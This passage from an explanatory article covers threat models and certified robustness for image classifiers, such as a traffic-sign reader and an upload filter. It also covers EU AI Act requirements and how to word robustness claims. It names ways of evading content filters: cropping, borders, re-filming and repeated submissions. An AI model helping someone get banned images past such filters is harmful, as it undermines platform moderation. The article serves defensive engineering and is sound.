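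| Sticker or dirt on the lens | Marks that stay in place from frame to frame | Automatic check while driving | Marks too faint for the check |
| Several changes at once | All the ranges above | Random sampling | No proof |
| Missing, covered or replaced sign | Any | Map and driving rules | Temporary signs; errors in the map |
| Altered image file | Any | Access control and signed software | No robustness proof applies |

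L2 distance does not appear in the table. A row for L2 certificates could be added to cover rounding or differences between two versions of the resizing software.

### An image-upload filter

A filter that blocks banned pictures on a social network faces a different attacker. The sender supplies the file and so controls every pixel, as an L2 certificate assumes, but has no reason to keep the change small. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who stream a boxing match without permission to viewers who don't mind visible changes to the picture. The streamers get past the matching software by cropping the picture, adding a large border or filming a television screen.

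The streamer's only firm constraint is that the fight stays watchable. Someone who wants to get any offensive picture onto the network has even more freedom, because they can start from whatever picture they like. Proving that a filter withstands small changes to one banned picture does not show that it will block the next one they try.

Gilmer and colleagues showed that a defence against small changes helps little when an attacker can make larger ones. They tested a leading defence for handwritten digits that nobody had broken within its limit on the change per pixel. When they changed only the background, leaving each digit perfectly readable, the defended network misclassified every picture. They also drew a straight line across the digit at a random angle, and typically needed six tries to cause an error. Handwritten digits are a simple test case, but neither attack has to be subtle,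 and the second requires no knowledge of the network.

An attacker may not need to alter anything. They can submit ordinary examples until the filter makes a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call a "test set attack". If a filter misses 1% of banned pictures, a sender who can try 100 unrelated ones has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the network closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to 5%. Limiting attempts therefore does more against this sender than any certified radius, as long as opening a new account is difficult. Any defence that raises the filter's error rate on ordinary pictures makes this attack easier.

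The operator of a filter can also collect the tricks people use this week and retrain on them, whereas the maker of a sign reader has to anticipate attacks on cars already sold. A sensible threat model for the filter lists common edits with generous ranges, such as crops that keep at least half the picture, borders, mirror images and re-filming. Software can remove plain borders before classification, and the operator can check every crop in a finite set. For re-filming and new pictures, the operator has only tests, limits on attempts and human review.

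### What official texts require

None of the main official texts sets a radius or a patch size for a camera. NIST's taxonomy is guidance on terms and methods, so a supplier can use it to describe an attacker precisely but can't pass or fail it. NIST states that randomized smoothing gives provable robustness against L2 attacks, usually for only some of the test images. It lists smoothing, adversarial training and formal verification as the three defences that have held up best, and notes that all three reduce accuracy and add computing time.

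In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use and take measures against attacks, including adversarial examples. These measures should fit the system's risks and context, so providers in effect need a threat model, though the Article doesn't prescribe one. The Commission must also encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms to those of machine-learning research.

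The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates on which the high-risk requirements take effect. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except those intended for public authorities, which have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

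Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, because vehicle type-approval law governs them. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that Articles 102 to 109 oblige the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules under the type-approval laws. The 2026 regulation also narrows the term "safety component". A system whose only purpose is to assist the user or add convenience does not perform a safety function, and the provider determines the purpose. A sign reader that only shows the speed limit on a screen might therefore fall outside the definition, while one meant to prevent speeding by braking the car would be much harder to exclude, even though the same sticker could fool both.

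Standards could supply the missing detail. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard, one listed in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated on 21 October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

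ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, is more closely related to certificates. It gives a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods (mathematical proofs) to assess the robustness of neural networks. It is not the harmonised standard on the Parliament's list, so following it brings no presumption of compliance with Article 15. A team that follows it also still needs a threat model to decide whether to prove robustness to a sticker or to faint noise.

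### Wording the claim

A short claim such as "certified robust" leaves readers to guess what range it covers. Cullen and colleagues warn about such wording and also recommend showing a model's certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A supplier can address both concerns by publishing one full statement about the test results and keeping each image's radius private.

For the 2022 smoothing result of Carlini and colleagues at radius 1, an accurate statement would read:

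The classifier correctly labelled 54.3% of 1,000 ImageNet test images. For each of these images, with 99.9% confidence, no change to the classifier's input with an L2 size of up to 1 can alter that label, where input values range from 0 to 1. This guarantee does not cover brightening a stored picture by one grey level, shifting it by one pixel or adding a visible sticker.

A statement about the sign reader has to add the camera, the crop and the driving rules. The figures below are illustrative, and a manufacturer would replace them with its own measurements:

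> For 60% of 2,000 test photographs of traffic signs, the classifier gave the correct label, and a mathematical proof shows that no single patch fitting inside an upright square of 35 by 35 pixels in its input can change that label. With the approved camera and an 80 cm crop, the proof covers one upright sticker up to 10 cm wide on a 60 cm sign, within 21 metres. It does not cover separate stickers, larger or tilted stickers, shadows, or a sign that the detector misses or crops wrongly, and it does not show that a sign on the road is free of tampering. In 300 recorded approaches to shaded signs, the car displayed no wrong limit, which puts the error rate on similar roads below 1% with 95% confidence, but no test searched for the worst possible shadow. The car must not exceed the map's speed limit based on this reading alone. This statement applies to software version 4.2 and expires when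 the camera, the detector or the crop changes.
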